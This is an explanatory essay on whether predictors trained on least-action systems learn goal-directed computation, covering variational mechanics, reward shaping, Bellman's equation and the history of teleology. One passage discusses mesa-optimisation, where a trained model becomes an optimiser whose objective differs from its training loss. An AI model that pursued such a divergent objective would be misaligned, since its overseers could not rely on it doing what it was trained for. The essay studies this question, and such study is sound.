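# Does learning to predict systems that obey variational principles produce goal-directed internal computation?

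## Variational laws, neural predictors and the question about them

A variational principle is a physical law about an object's whole path, whereas Newton's second law gives the object's acceleration at each moment from the force acting on it. The principle assigns a number to every path the object could take between two points. The real path is the one at which this number is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path don't change the number to first order. In mechanics the number is the action, and the law is usually called the principle of least action. David Tong's Cambridge lecture notes, *The Lagrangian Formalism*, state that all the fundamental laws of physics can take this form, including electromagnetism, general relativity and the standard model of particle physics.

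Neural networks can learn to forecast such systems from examples, without being given the law. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes until the outputs match the data. Variational laws read like descriptions of purpose. For example, light takes the quickest route, and a ball takes the path of least action. This raises the question of whether a network that learns a law in the form of an optimisation might also learn to optimise.

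That suspicion combines three claims that need separate evidence, because any one of them could be true of a network without the others. The network might represent the system it predicts as seeking something. It might compute its forecasts by search, trying candidate paths until it finds the one with stationary action. Or it might have goals of its own, which would be a fact about the network in general, not about how it predicts pendulums.

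### The action of a thrown ball

A 1 kg ball is thrown straight up and lands 2 seconds later at the height it left. Taking the acceleration of gravity as 10 m/s², the ball's Lagrangian, its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, is L = ½v² − 10y, where y is its height in metres and v its velocity. The action, S, is the integral of L over the two seconds.

Many curves start at height zero and return there after two seconds. Consider only the family y = a·t(2 − t), in which a is the peak height. The velocity along such a curve is 2a(1 − t), so the kinetic energy adds up to 4a²/3 over the flight and the potential energy to 40a/3. The action is the difference:

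S = 4a²/3 − 40a/3

| Peak height a (m) | Launch speed (m/s) | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| 5 | 10 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 65.3 | 93.3 | −28 |
| 10 | 20 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

The action is lowest at a = 5, where its slope, 8a/3 − 40/3, is zero. This gives y = 10t − 5t², the real flight of a ball that leaves the hand at 10 m/s and whose upward velocity falls by 10 m/s every second.

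Richard Feynman's lecture on the subject, *A special lecture*, explains why the answer falls in between. Potential energy enters the action with a minus sign, so time spent high up lowers the action. But the ball has a fixed time to go up and come back, so going higher means moving faster, which raises the action. The kinetic part grows with the square of the height and the potential part only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain height the added kinetic energy raises the action by more than the added potential energy lowers it.

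The family above contains only parabolas, whereas the principle covers every path with the same endpoints. If we add to the ball's real path any deviation η(t) that is zero at launch and at landing, the action rises by exactly ½∫(dη/dt)² dt. This is never negative, so no other path has a lower action. In other systems the real path can be a saddle point of the action rather than a minimum, so "least" is a loose name for the principle.

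### From the whole path to the next moment

Nobody needs to compare paths in order to use the principle, because it implies a rule that holds at each instant. Write q for position and v for velocity, and shift the path by a small amount δq(t). To first order the action changes by

δS = ∫ [ (∂L/∂q)·δq + (∂L/∂v)·d(δq)/dt ] dt

Integrating the second term by parts takes the time derivative off δq. The step leaves a boundary term, (∂L/∂v)·δq evaluated at the two ends, and this vanishes because both ends of the path stay fixed. What remains is

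δS = ∫ [ ∂L/∂q − d/dt(∂L/∂v) ]·δq dt

and for a stationary path it has to be zero whatever δq is. Feynman's way of finishing is to choose a δq that is zero everywhere except for a blip around one moment. The integral can then vanish only if the expression in square brackets is zero at that moment, and the blip could have been anywhere. So at every moment

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For the ball, ∂L/∂v is v and ∂L/∂y is −10, which gives dv/dt = −10, the usual equation for free fall.

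William Rowan Hamilton's version uses momentum instead of velocity. The momentum is p = ∂L/∂v, and the Hamiltonian is H = pv − L, a function of position and momentum that usually equals the total energy. Hamilton's equations are dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. The ball has a mass of 1 kg, so p equals v and H = ½p² + 10y. The equations become dy/dt = p and dp/dt = −10, which describe the same motion as before. H stays at 50 joules throughout the flight, all of it kinetic at launch and all of it potential at the 5-metre peak.

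*Principle of Least Action Interactive* (Taylor and Tuleja, 2003) quotes Feynman's contrast between least action, "a grand statement about the whole path", and a force law, which gives the way "you inch your way along the path". The two laws agree because any short section of a least-action path must also have the least action between its two ends. Otherwise, changing that section alone would lower the total action.

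### Two endpoints or one

The derivation fixed both ends of the path, but a forecaster knows only the start. In the ball example, the landing, at height zero after two seconds, was an input, and the launch speed of 10 m/s was the result. Someone who has just watched the ball leave the hand knows its height and speed and has to predict the landing.

Horowitz and Rothkopf (2026), in *Hamilton Revised*, treat this as a conceptual defect in the textbook account. They write that to know the final position in advance is "to possess acausal information". They add that problems with both ends fixed can have one solution, none or many, whereas a starting position and velocity determine a unique path under Newton's law. The mismatch rarely causes trouble in practice because, as *From Exact Space-Time Symmetry Conservation to Automatic Mesh Refinement* (2026) explains, the Euler–Lagrange equations can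 be solved forward in time from initial data alone, even though their derivation assumed final data as well.

The physicist Ken Wharton argues in *The Universe is not a Computer* (2012) that the choice between a variational law and the matching moment-by-moment law matters, although the two are usually considered equivalent, because they have different inputs and outputs. Fermat's principle, that light takes the quickest route between two points, requires both points and gives the angle at which the ray sets out, whereas Snell's law of refraction requires the angle and gives where the ray ends up. Wharton is concerned with quantum theory, but the distinction also applies to forecasting. A network that must predict a later state from a starting state has the same kind of inputs and outputs as Snell's law.

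Variational methods can still be used in forecasting despite this mismatch. Horowitz and Rothkopf derive an action principle that needs only the initial position and momentum. It uses two copies of the path and takes the Lagrangian of one minus the Lagrangian of the other, plus a term containing the initial momentum. The average of the copies is fixed at the start, and their difference is fixed at the end. In the solution, the difference is zero throughout, so both copies follow the ordinary path. A predictor could in principle implement such a rule, but it would be considerably less compact than the one in the ball example, and compactness is a large part of why anyone would expect a network to learn a variational law.

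### What training optimises and what the trained network computes

A next-state predictor is a network that takes a system's present state, or its recent history, and outputs the state a short time later. To forecast further ahead, one feeds each output back in as the next input. For the ball, with a time step of a tenth of a second, the correct outputs are simple:

new height = y + 0.1v − 0.05

new velocity = v − 1

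A network is trained to reduce its loss, a score of how wrong its predictions are. A common loss is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), for example, describes two models that predict mechanical systems from images. One repeatedly predicts visual features and decodes positions and velocities from them. The other decodes the initial state once, then advances it step by step with a learned mechanics module, which has its own training on errors in acceleration and energy balance. Both models train on errors in the visual features and on mean squared errors in position and velocity.

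A loss of this sort depends only on the network's predictions, not on how the network computes them. A network that carried out the two additions above would predict the ball with zero error, and so would one that generated a thousand candidate paths, found the one with stationary action and output its first step. If training produces one of these networks and not the other, the cause must be the network's architecture and size, or which solutions the training procedure finds easily, rather than the loss.

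Training is itself an optimisation, which causes much of the confusion around this topic. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. This search has an objective, but it ends when training stops, leaving a fixed function. For example, a program might need thousands of rounds of adjustment to find the constants −0.05 and −1 in the ball's update rule, but applying the finished rule takes only addition.

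A trained network can nevertheless run a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for when a learned model is itself an optimiser, and raised the problem that the model's objective may differ from the loss it was trained on. Researchers disagree about how often to expect this. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that where developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, most of the optimising will generally happen in training, and the result will be "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". It mentions Go, chess and shogi as problems where this approach already runs into difficulty. Forecasting a ball's motion a tenth of a second ahead looks much more like the heuristic case than like chess.

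Some physics programs search explicitly over paths, and a network would have to do something similar for the suspicion to be right. Taylor and Tuleja built a display in which the user throws an apple that must come back to the hand after 3 seconds. The path is a chain of straight segments, and the user drags the joints up and down, one after another, until no further move lowers the action. A button marked HUNT makes the computer do the same with many more joints. *Nature's Cost Function* lowers the action by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, but adjusts the points of the path instead of weights. It recovers nearly exact motion for six physical systems. In both cases people wrote the search procedure and the formula for the action, so neither shows a network learning such a procedure from being trained to predict.

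*Physics of Learning* (2025) applies least action to a different question. It postulates that learning itself follows a stationary path and derives several standard learning algorithms from that assumption. If correct, this would describe learning processes regardless of what the data were about, but it would leave open what a trained network does when it receives the height and speed of a ball.

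### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting goal-directed computation in a predictor of physical systems can be set out as follows.

1. The system's dynamics are equivalent to a rule that makes some quantity, such as the action, stationary.
2. Training for accuracy favours that compact description, so the network comes to represent the quantity.
3. A network that represents the quantity uses it by searching for the stationary path.
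4. Such a search is goal-directed.

If all four claims hold, a network trained only to predict carries out goal-directed computation, meaning that it selects outputs by how well they serve an objective it represents and would select different ones if that objective changed. This argument is a reconstruction from existing claims, and no author seems to have defended all four together.

Some of the question's appeal comes from the language used to describe variational principles. Feynman introduces the principle of least action with a driver who must get from home to school in a set time and could accelerate, dawdle or reverse. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a machine-learning paper, says of a thrown ball that minimising the action selects the trajectory that "optimally trades off" its fast-moving and high-potential alternatives. Such language is natural shorthand for the mathematics,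 and physicists and philosophers have long argued over whether it is anything more. But a network trained on heights and velocities is not exposed to this language, and its data would be the same if nobody had ever written down an action.

Premise 1 is secure for the ball and for the other idealised, frictionless systems that such experiments typically use. There is also some reason to believe Premise 2. A system of N particles has 3N equations of motion, all of which follow from a single function, so a learner under pressure to find a compact description might be expected to find that function. But the description that is simplest for a physicist may not be the simplest for a network. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) builds on a 2025 experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on planetary orbits. The transformer predicted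 the orbits very accurately, yet gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data. Force is a more basic quantity than action, and it is the one most obviously needed to predict the next state. If a network can predict orbits accurately without representing even force, accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a network represents action.

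Premise 3 looks the most open to objection. One can use the Euler–Lagrange equation to compute the current acceleration from a Lagrangian, then step forward in time. This makes full use of the Lagrangian without comparing paths. The premise therefore needs a reason why a network would search over whole paths rather than step locally when its task specifies a starting point but no endpoint. Premise 4 depends on a contested definition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties in inferring goals from either a model's behaviour or its internal activations.

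Even a sound version of the argument would not show that the network has goals of its own. A predictor that searched for stationary paths would have an objective within that one calculation, as a route planner does. The four premises do not imply that it has any goal beyond making the forecast.

### Who has come near the question

No published experiment appears to have tested this argument directly by training a next-state predictor on a variational system and checking whether it searches over paths. Several lines of work are closely related.

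Arbital's unfinished essay *Teleological Measure and agency* is the closest in spirit to this question. It opens with the law of least action as an example of a system that is easier to describe by what it optimises than by its mechanism, then tries to define a goal without reference to human psychology. The definition starts with all computable universes, weighted so that simpler ones count for more, and keeps those that contain the process of interest. These universes are run forward, and the weight that flows into each state is added up over time, with later steps discounted. The process drives the world towards the states that collect a great deal of weight, and the totals serve as its utility function. The essay acknowledges a serious problem. Under reversible laws every state has exactly one predecessor, so trajectories never merge and weight cannot accumulate. The frictionless mechanics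 at the start of the essay is reversible, so the definition is least useful for the systems that inspired it. The essay proposes grouping similar states together, as physicists do when they define entropy. Its section on mathematical properties reads "To be researched", and it does not discuss trained networks.

According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper on the free-energy principle, particles with conservative dynamics always follow paths of least action and thereby comply with the optimality principles of Bayesian decision theory. The free-energy principle is a theory of self-organising systems, and "particle" here means anything with internal states that can be separated from what lies outside it. The result concerns how things move rather than what they have learned, so it is hard to see how it could be used to distinguish a network that has learned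 mechanics from one that has not.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to test for goal-directedness, at least in behaviour. It describes a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given what the system does. The paper demonstrates this on an object moving around a small grid. It gives planets orbiting a star as an example of something people find easier to understand mechanically. Planets also obey a variational principle, so the four-premise argument starts from systems that the paper clearly contrasts with agents.

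*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that learned optimisation is the natural answer to any "sufficiently difficult" training objective, partly because different networks tend to converge on similar ways of processing the same data. This would give premise 3 some support if forecasting a mechanical system counted as sufficiently difficult, but the paper is not about physics.

Experiments that examine the internal computation of networks trained to predict physical systems have looked for things other than goal-directedness. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) investigates what algorithm transformers run when they forecast and how it relates to classical modelling methods. This is the right kind of evidence for premise 3, though the study does not frame its question in terms of goals. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, by Wetzel, Ha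 and colleagues (2025), devotes sections to conserved quantities, symmetries and the discovery of symbolic rules, but none to goal-directed computation. Researchers have established methods for testing whether a network has found the energy of a pendulum, but evidence on whether it does anything like pursuing a stationary path has to be pieced together from results gathered for other purposes.

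## What a variational law leaves open about a system

The thrown ball satisfies premise 1, and its path also minimises the action, which is largely why the law resembles a description of purpose. But over a long enough time, most mechanical systems do not take the path of least action. Even the ball's flight could be derived from many quantities other than the action.

### When the action is not least

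Take a weight on a spring, with unit mass and unit frequency. Its Lagrangian is L = ½v² − ½x², and a full swing takes 2π, or about 6.28, seconds. One possible motion is to stay at rest at x = 0, and the action of that path is zero. Compare it with a path that moves out and back once in a time T, x = ε·sin(πt/T). Squared sines and cosines both average one half over the interval, so this path's action is

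(ε²T/4)(π²/T² − 1)

For T = 2, the change in action is +0.73ε², so resting has the lower action. For T = 4, it is −0.38ε², so moving out and back has the lower action, and increasing ε lowers it without limit. Resting is a stationary path in both cases because the change in action has no first-order term in ε.

*When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) extends the calculation to every variation by writing each one as a sum of waves, where each wave has a whole number n of half-cycles. The waves contribute separately to the change in action, and the formula for each contribution has n²π² in place of π². The table gives the change in action in units of ε².

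| Duration T (s) | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.73 | +4.43 | +10.60 |
| π | 0 | +2.36 | +6.28 |
| 4 | −0.38 | +1.47 | +4.55 |
| 7 | −1.40 | −0.34 | +1.42 |

A row with both signs describes a saddle point. The Lagrangian is quadratic, so the same numbers hold around every motion of the spring, not just the resting one.

The change comes at T = π, half a period. If several identical weights leave x = 0 at different speeds, each follows x = v₀·sin t, and all return to x = 0 at t = π. This meeting point is conjugate to the starting point. Gray and Taylor call it the kinetic focus and define it as the earliest point where a second real path, launched from the same start at a slightly different velocity, rejoins the first in the limit as the difference in velocity shrinks to zero. *The principle of stationary action in the calculus of variations* (2012) defines conjugate points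 through the Jacobi equation, which governs small gaps between neighbouring paths. For the spring, this equation is f″ + f = 0, and two times are conjugate if some non-zero solution vanishes at both, as sin t does at 0 and π. A path that stops before the conjugate point has the least action among nearby paths, and one that continues past it is a saddle point of the action. Similarly, a great-circle route from the north pole is the shortest one until it passes the south pole.

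Two balls thrown upwards from the same spot at different speeds drift apart at a constant rate and never meet again while in flight. The ball therefore has no conjugate point, so its action is a minimum however long the flight. According to Gray and Taylor, whether paths meet again depends on how the force varies with position. Paths reconverge where the restoring force grows with distance, as a spring's does, and Gray and Taylor describe the potentials in which this never happens as a comparatively small class. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) finds the same switch from minimum to saddle point in one-dimensional systems that lose energy, such as through friction.

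Whether the action is a minimum therefore depends on the time interval chosen for the calculation. The spring's motion over 4 seconds includes its motion over the first 2, but the action is a minimum only over the shorter interval. If the spring's aim were least action, it would achieve that aim over every interval shorter than 3.14 seconds and miss it over longer ones. This matters because the teleological reading of the law originally required a true minimum, as Veldman (2023) recounts in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*.

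In general, short segments of a real path have the least action. Gray and Taylor add that if every short segment of a curve has this property, the curve must be a real path. So a predictor that advances the system by small steps would lose nothing by ignoring the action of the whole path. A predictor that searched whole paths for the lowest action would fail on the 4-second spring, because the action has no lowest value there. It would have to search for a path of stationary action instead.

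### Many Lagrangians for one motion

Gray and Taylor also prove that the action is never a maximum, because adding tiny, rapid wiggles to a path always raises its kinetic energy. This result depends on a sign convention, since multiplying the Lagrangian by −1 leaves the Euler–Lagrange equation and the motion unchanged but turns every minimum into a maximum.

Other changes are less obvious. One can add to a Lagrangian the total time derivative of any function of position and time. The integral of a derivative depends only on its values at the two ends, which all the candidate paths share, so every candidate's action shifts by the same amount. For the ball, adding the derivative of t·y, which is y + tv, gives

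L = ½v² − 9y + tv

The Euler–Lagrange equation is now d(v + t)/dt = −9, so dv/dt is still −10. The coefficient of y has changed from 10 to 9 without affecting the flight, even though it looks like the strength of gravity. The Hamiltonian is now ½v² + 9y, which does not stay constant while the ball is in the air.

The Lagrangian of a free particle, which moves at constant velocity, can be replaced more drastically. Both L = v² and L = v⁴ give this motion, because the first makes 2v constant and the second makes 4v³ constant. But the two do not differ by a total time derivative, and they rank the paths the particle does not take, such as the other ways to cover 10 metres in 10 seconds, in different orders.

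| Path | Action with v² | Action with v⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s throughout | 10 | 10 |
| At rest for 5 s, then 2 m/s for 5 s | 20 | 80 |
| 0.6 m/s for 8 s, then 2.6 m/s for 2 s | 16.4 | 92.4 |

The steady path has the lowest action in both columns, but the other two paths swap order. If the particle's objective were an action, its motion would not show which of the two actions it was.

Restricting the form of the Lagrangian removes most of this freedom. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego, 2026) considers Lagrangians made of the usual kinetic energy, a position-dependent potential, and a term linear in velocity. For a free particle, the only Lagrangians of this form that give the correct equation of motion are the kinetic energy plus a total time derivative. Physicists have good reasons to prefer this form,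 including that it extends easily to interacting particles. There would have to be a separate reason for a network trained on positions and velocities to use it.

Premise 2 therefore has a gap, because it refers to "the quantity" that a network comes to represent when more than one quantity could serve. An experimenter who looks for ½v² − 10y inside a network might miss a different Lagrangian that the network uses instead. Replacing one represented objective with another is also an imperfect test for goal-directed computation, because the objective can change without changing the forecast. For a free particle, a network that searched for the path with the lowest total of v² would give the same forecast after a switch to v⁴.

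### Rewards are not unique either

A system with many possible Lagrangians could still have a goal, because the same kind of ambiguity affects systems designed to pursue one. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes moves that take it from one state to another, and receives a numerical reward for each. Its policy is its rule for choosing moves, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The total usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

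Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent's rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. Over an endless run with a bounded potential, this leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a door. Ignoring the discount, a designer can also give it one point for every step towards the door without changing the best policy, provided it loses one point for every step away. Without that penalty, the robot could collect points forever by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based. They also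 proved that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison with mechanics explicit. Its table pairs the Lagrangian with the reward, the action with the total reward, and the addition of a total time derivative with the addition of a potential-based reward. The paper also strengthens the earlier theorem. It shows that knowing some transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room, doesn't make other additions to the reward safe, provided the agent could still have control over which of the possible next states it reaches.

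The ambiguity can extend to the learning process. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good each move is. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably. An observer could not tell which reward function such a learner had, yet it would be odd to conclude from this that it was not pursuing reward. So ambiguity alone is not evidence against a variational system having a goal.

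The parallel between reinforcement learning and physics has limits, some of which Jenner and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning usually uses discrete time steps, its outcomes are often random, and the Euler–Lagrange equations do not carry over to it easily. An optimal agent also maximises its total reward, whereas a physical path only has to make the action stationary.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues also requires that the change in reward leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Replacing v² with v⁴ fails a comparable test, because the two give the same motion only when no force acts. With gravity added, ½v² − 10y gives an acceleration of −10 m/s², while ¼v⁴ − 10y gives −10/(3v²), which is only −0.03 m/s² for a ball moving at 10 m/s. Adding a total time derivative, by contrast, leaves the motion unchanged whatever else the Lagrangian contains. Observing a system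 under many different forces would therefore reduce the ambiguity about its Lagrangian without eliminating it.

### Which systems have an action at all

Premise 1 would still be informative if only a few systems obeyed variational laws. Identifying those systems is called the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. Given the equations of motion, the task is to find a Lagrangian that produces them or prove that none exists. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) dates the problem to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887, though Sonin had solved a more general version for single equations in 1886.

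The answer depends on how much rewriting one allows. A damped spring, with its friction proportional to velocity, obeys dv/dt = −x − cv. *Direct and Inverse Variational Problems on Time Scales* (2016) shows that an equation of this type is not an Euler–Lagrange equation as it stands, but becomes one after rewriting. Multiplying it by eᶜᵗ is enough, and the Lagrangian is then

L = eᶜᵗ(½v² − ½x²)

This also describes a frictionless spring whose mass and stiffness both grow exponentially. The two springs move identically, so no one could tell them apart from a record of positions and velocities.

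For several equations, the multiplier becomes a table of functions g with one row and one column per variable. The Helmholtz conditions specify which multipliers work, and *A generalization of Szebehely's inverse problem of dynamics* (2013) gives them for forces that don't depend explicitly on time. The table must be symmetric and invertible, and its entries must be the second derivatives of a single function of velocity. Another condition fixes how the entries change along the motion, and the last is a symmetry requirement involving the forces. With one variable, only the condition on change along the motion restricts the multiplier, and it always has a solution, at least locally. A single equation is therefore always variational, as *Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014) notes. Jesse Douglas classified all pairs of equations in 1941, but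 systems of three or more still have no complete classification.

Some pairs do fail. Suppose y is an ordinary spring, and its velocity pushes a second object x that has no effect on y in return:

d²x/dt² = −dy/dt

d²y/dt² = −y

The symmetry requirement forces the entry of g that links x and y to be zero. The condition on change over time makes that entry grow at a rate equal to half the x entry, so the x entry must be zero too. The table then has a row of zeros and cannot be inverted, so no Lagrangian in x and y alone produces exactly these motions.

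Classical variational principles also do not describe motion under certain constraints, as Prince and colleagues note. For example, when a wheel rolls without slipping, its velocity is constrained in a way that can't be reduced to a constraint on its position. Prince and colleagues show that Lagrangians with different external forces can lead to the same motion under this type of constraint. Even perfect data would then not reveal which forces were acting.

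### An action for almost anything

Adding extra variables removes most of these failures. Take any equation dv/dt = F(x, v), introduce a second variable y, and define the action as

S = ∫ y·(dv/dt − F) dt

S is stationary with respect to y only if the bracket is zero at every moment, which is the original equation. This method works for friction and for the one-way push above. Every real path has zero action, and the only "objective" is that the equation should hold.

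Harry Bateman's 1931 treatment of the damped spring pairs the spring with a mirror image that gains energy as the spring loses it. Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, developed a general method that starts from the mismatch between fixed endpoints and starting conditions. He shows that eliminating one of two coupled oscillators from the ordinary action gives the wrong equation for the other, because the force on it then depends partly on its own future positions.

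Galley's remedy is the doubling of the path that Horowitz and Rothkopf later used, plus a function K that couples the two copies:

S = ∫ [ L(copy 1) − L(copy 2) + K ] dt

If K is zero, the method gives the ordinary Euler–Lagrange equation. With a suitable K, it gives drag proportional to velocity or to its square, and eliminating the second oscillator no longer makes the present depend on the future. *Quantization of nonlinear non-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) notes that Bateman's Lagrangian already has the form Galley's method requires.

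In some cases K follows from physics that the description leaves out, such as the many small oscillators that absorb a larger one's energy. In others, as with drag, physicists choose K to reproduce the force they already observe. *The principle of stationary nonconservative action for classical mechanics and field theories* (2014) allows the doubled Lagrangian to be an arbitrary function of the two copies, their velocities and time. Because the choice is so free, we learn very little about a system from the fact that it has an action. A cooling cup of coffee has one, and so does a room whose heater responds in proportion to the cold, but only the room has anything like a target.

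Limiting premise 1 to ordinary actions, which have no extra variables and no explicit dependence on time, would exclude some systems that seem goal-directed and keep some that don't. The distinction is real, and *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) gives a criterion for separating the conservative part of a doubled Lagrangian from the rest. But a marble in a bowl with friction, which has no ordinary action, comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, which is the sort of behaviour that invites talk of goals. Without friction, the marble has an ordinary action but rolls back and forth for ever.

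### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation and Bellman's equation

The closest formal link between mechanics and goal-seeking is an equation that both use. In mechanics, let S(y, t) be the action of the ball's real path from a fixed launch to height y at time t. The slope of S with respect to height is the ball's momentum, and S obeys the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

∂S/∂t + ½(∂S/∂y)² + 10y = 0

In control theory, Richard Bellman's equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. To apply it to the ball, imagine a controller that sets the velocity at every moment, pays a cost of L per second and must reach height zero at t = 2. If C(y, t) is the lowest cost still to come, then over a very short time Bellman's equation becomes

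−∂C/∂t = min over v of [ ½v² − 10y + v·∂C/∂y ]

The best velocity is v = −∂C/∂y. Substituting it gives exactly the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, with S = −C. The sign differs because C is the action still to come and S is the action so far.

*Physics of Learning* compares the physical Hamiltonian with the one in control theory, which is the reward plus the state's rate of change multiplied by a quantity that acts as momentum. The paper derives Bellman's equation from stationarity and presents this as textbook control theory. The derivation uses a reward in place of the Lagrangian but doesn't specify what the reward is.

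This connection shows that the ball's flight solves an optimal control problem, and that an optimal controller's path can obey equations like those of mechanics. Finding such equations in a system's motion therefore can't establish whether the system is more like the controller or the ball. The match also fails for the spring after half a swing. Over a 4-second interval, the quantity to be minimized has no lower limit, so no optimal controller exists, but the spring keeps moving and its path still makes that quantity stationary.

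The ball's control problem is also unusual because it doesn't separate what the ball can do from what it would be trying to achieve. The controller may choose any velocity, and the cost function contains all the physics. By contrast, a driver trying to save fuel faces limits set by the engine and a cost set by the price of fuel, so raising the price changes the best way to drive without changing the engine.

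A network could in principle use C without comparing any paths. If τ is the time left before landing, then

C = y²/(2τ) − 5yτ − 25τ³/6

and the best velocity is v = 5τ − y/τ. This gives 10 m/s at launch and zero at the 5-metre peak, as it should. But the rule takes the time and place of landing as inputs, which a forecaster does not have.

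## Whether least-action laws involve ends

A rule that requires the time and place of landing to calculate the launch speed invites an old objection. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the law of refraction from his principle of the quickest route. According to the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, quoted in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem* (Farr, 2021), critics immediately complained that this credited nature with foreknowledge. A ray leaving a lamp in the air would have to take account of where in the water it would end up. *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) discusses Feynman's version of the puzzle: does light "smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other"?

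### From least time to least action

Fermat was competing with René Descartes, who had published the law of refraction in 1637 and derived it by comparing light to tennis balls hit through thin cloth. As McDonough (2009) recounts in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*, Fermat thought the derivation was fallacious, tried a different approach, and was astonished that it gave essentially the same law.

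The calculation is short. Suppose light crosses a flat surface from air into water, at an angle α to the perpendicular in air and β in water. Moving the crossing point a small distance δ along the surface lengthens the path in air by δ·sin α and shortens the path in water by δ·sin β. If the speeds are v₁ in air and v₂ in water, the travel time changes by

δ·(sin α/v₁ − sin β/v₂)

This is zero when sin α/sin β = v₁/v₂, which is the law of refraction.

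Descartes's followers objected that light travels faster in water than in air, as they believed, in which case its actual route would not be the quickest. They also pointed out that light reflecting off a concave mirror can take the longest reflected route instead of the shortest. For example, a lamp and an eye might sit on one diameter of a circular mirror with a radius of 1 metre, half a metre either side of the centre. Light that reflects at a point equally far from both travels 2.24 metres. A route touching the mirror 30 degrees further round would be 2.19 metres, and one touching it at the end of the diameter would be 2 metres. Fermat replied that one should measure against a flat plane touching the mirror at the point of reflection, which his opponents considered an ad hoc repair.

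Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that light takes the "most determined" path instead of the quickest, meaning the path that is unique with respect to ease. He defined ease as distance multiplied by the resistance of the material. He found the most determined path by setting a derivative to zero, so his principle covered longest routes as well as shortest ones. By referring to resistance instead of speed, he also avoided the dispute over where light travels faster. McDonough argues that laws like this gave Leibniz a "thin" notion of teleology, free of the medieval commitments that had made final causes disreputable. By McDonough's rough definition, an explanation is teleological if it appeals to an outcome or consequence of the thing it explains.

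Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis wanted a more substantial kind of purpose. According to *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*, he meant that nature avoids doing anything unnecessary. In 1744 he identified the quantity that nature minimizes as mass times velocity times distance, added up along the path. This was the original "action", a different quantity from the modern one.

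Maupertuis accepted Newton's view that light speeds up in denser materials. On that view, least time gives the wrong law of refraction, but minimising Maupertuis's own quantity, action, gives the right one. Moving the crossing point changes the action in proportion to v₁·sin α − v₂·sin β. This change is zero at the minimum, so sin α/sin β = v₂/v₁, the inverse of Fermat's ratio. For light entering water from air, the measured ratio of sines is about 1.33. Light must therefore be 1.33 times faster in air if it minimises time, and 1.33 times faster in water if it minimises action. Both principles fit every measured angle, so measuring angles alone could not establish which quantity light minimises. In the nineteenth century, experiments by Fizeau and Foucault showed that light is faster in air, as Fermat's principle requires.

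Maupertuis took the simplicity and generality of his principle as evidence of a wise creator. Leonhard Euler had probably arrived at an equivalent principle first, for a particle moving under various forces, though he always credited Maupertuis. Euler hoped that someone would find the final causes behind the principle.

### The argument for ends

The complaint about foreknowledge rests on an argument that does not depend on God, or on light in particular:

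- A least-action law refers to the system's final state.
- The law selects the actual path from among the possible ones.
- Whatever selects by outcome acts for an end.

If all three are true, a thrown ball acts for an end.

The textbook law refers to the final state, but Glick points out that this state is part of the question, whereas in a teleological explanation it would be part of the answer. When someone drinks in order to stop being thirsty, the end state is the purpose of the drinking. In the ball example, we take it as given that the ball left the hand and came back two seconds later, and ask why it flew as it did in between. The law also holds equally well if we stop the calculation halfway up, so if the final point were the ball's goal, every point on the flight would be a goal too. One could reply that each point is the best step towards the last one. Glick answers that this does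 not solve the problem, because there is nothing good about the last point.

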